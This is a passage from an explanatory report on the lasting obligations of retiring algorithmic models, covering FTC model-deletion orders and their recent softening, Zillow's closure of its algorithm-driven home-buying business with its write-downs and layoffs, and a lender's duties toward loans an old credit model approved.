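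New orders of this kind now look less likely. An FTC official earlier called algorithm disgorgement a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to IAPP. More recently, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained available, according to Law360.

DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a January 2025 executive order as a significant shift in federal AI policy. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation, as Inside Privacy reports. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This is evidence of the FTC's direction, but the case concerned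 false reviews, so it doesn't show that the FTC has given up model deletion as a remedy. A firm should still record where its training data came from, because a later commission could return to the earlier policy within the model's lifetime.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them through a service called Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm to forecast prices. Zillow's closure of the business is unusually well documented, although the company was not a supervised bank and no authority made it stop.

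In October 2021 Zillow paused new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying service (Zillow Group, 2021). Chief executive Rich Barton said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for.

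Zillow still had homes under contract to buy when it closed the service. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%* counted more than 9,800 unsold homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a report that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

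Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the final figures for the year. The write-downs came to $407.9 million, of which $211.0 million concerned homes that Zillow still owned on 31 December. GeekWire reports that the total was less than the company had feared because homes resold for more than expected in the fourth quarter. Restructuring cost a further $72.2 million, including $60.8 million for laying off employees and $10.0 million for ending contracts. The business segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

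Zillow cut about a quarter of its staff. Press reports put the workforce at either 6,400 or 8,000, so between 1,600 and 2,000 people lost their jobs. In its *Notice Pursuant to WARN Act* (2021), Zillow told Colorado officials that it expected layoffs there to begin on 3 January 2022 and continue through that year.

The filings don't separate the algorithm's errors from management's decision to buy so many homes, or from the shortage of capacity to renovate and resell them, so they are weak evidence about the model's quality. They are much better evidence that the obligations created by using a model can continue after the firm stops using it, since Zillow had to keep buying, financing and selling homes after it had given up on forecasting their prices.

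A lender has the same problem for longer. If its loans run for three years and every approved applicant borrows, about 1.3 million loans that the old model approved are still open when it retires. Those customers will have complaints, and some will default. The lender therefore needs a named person responsible for these loans, and a loss forecast that works without the old model, until the last loan is repaid or written off.
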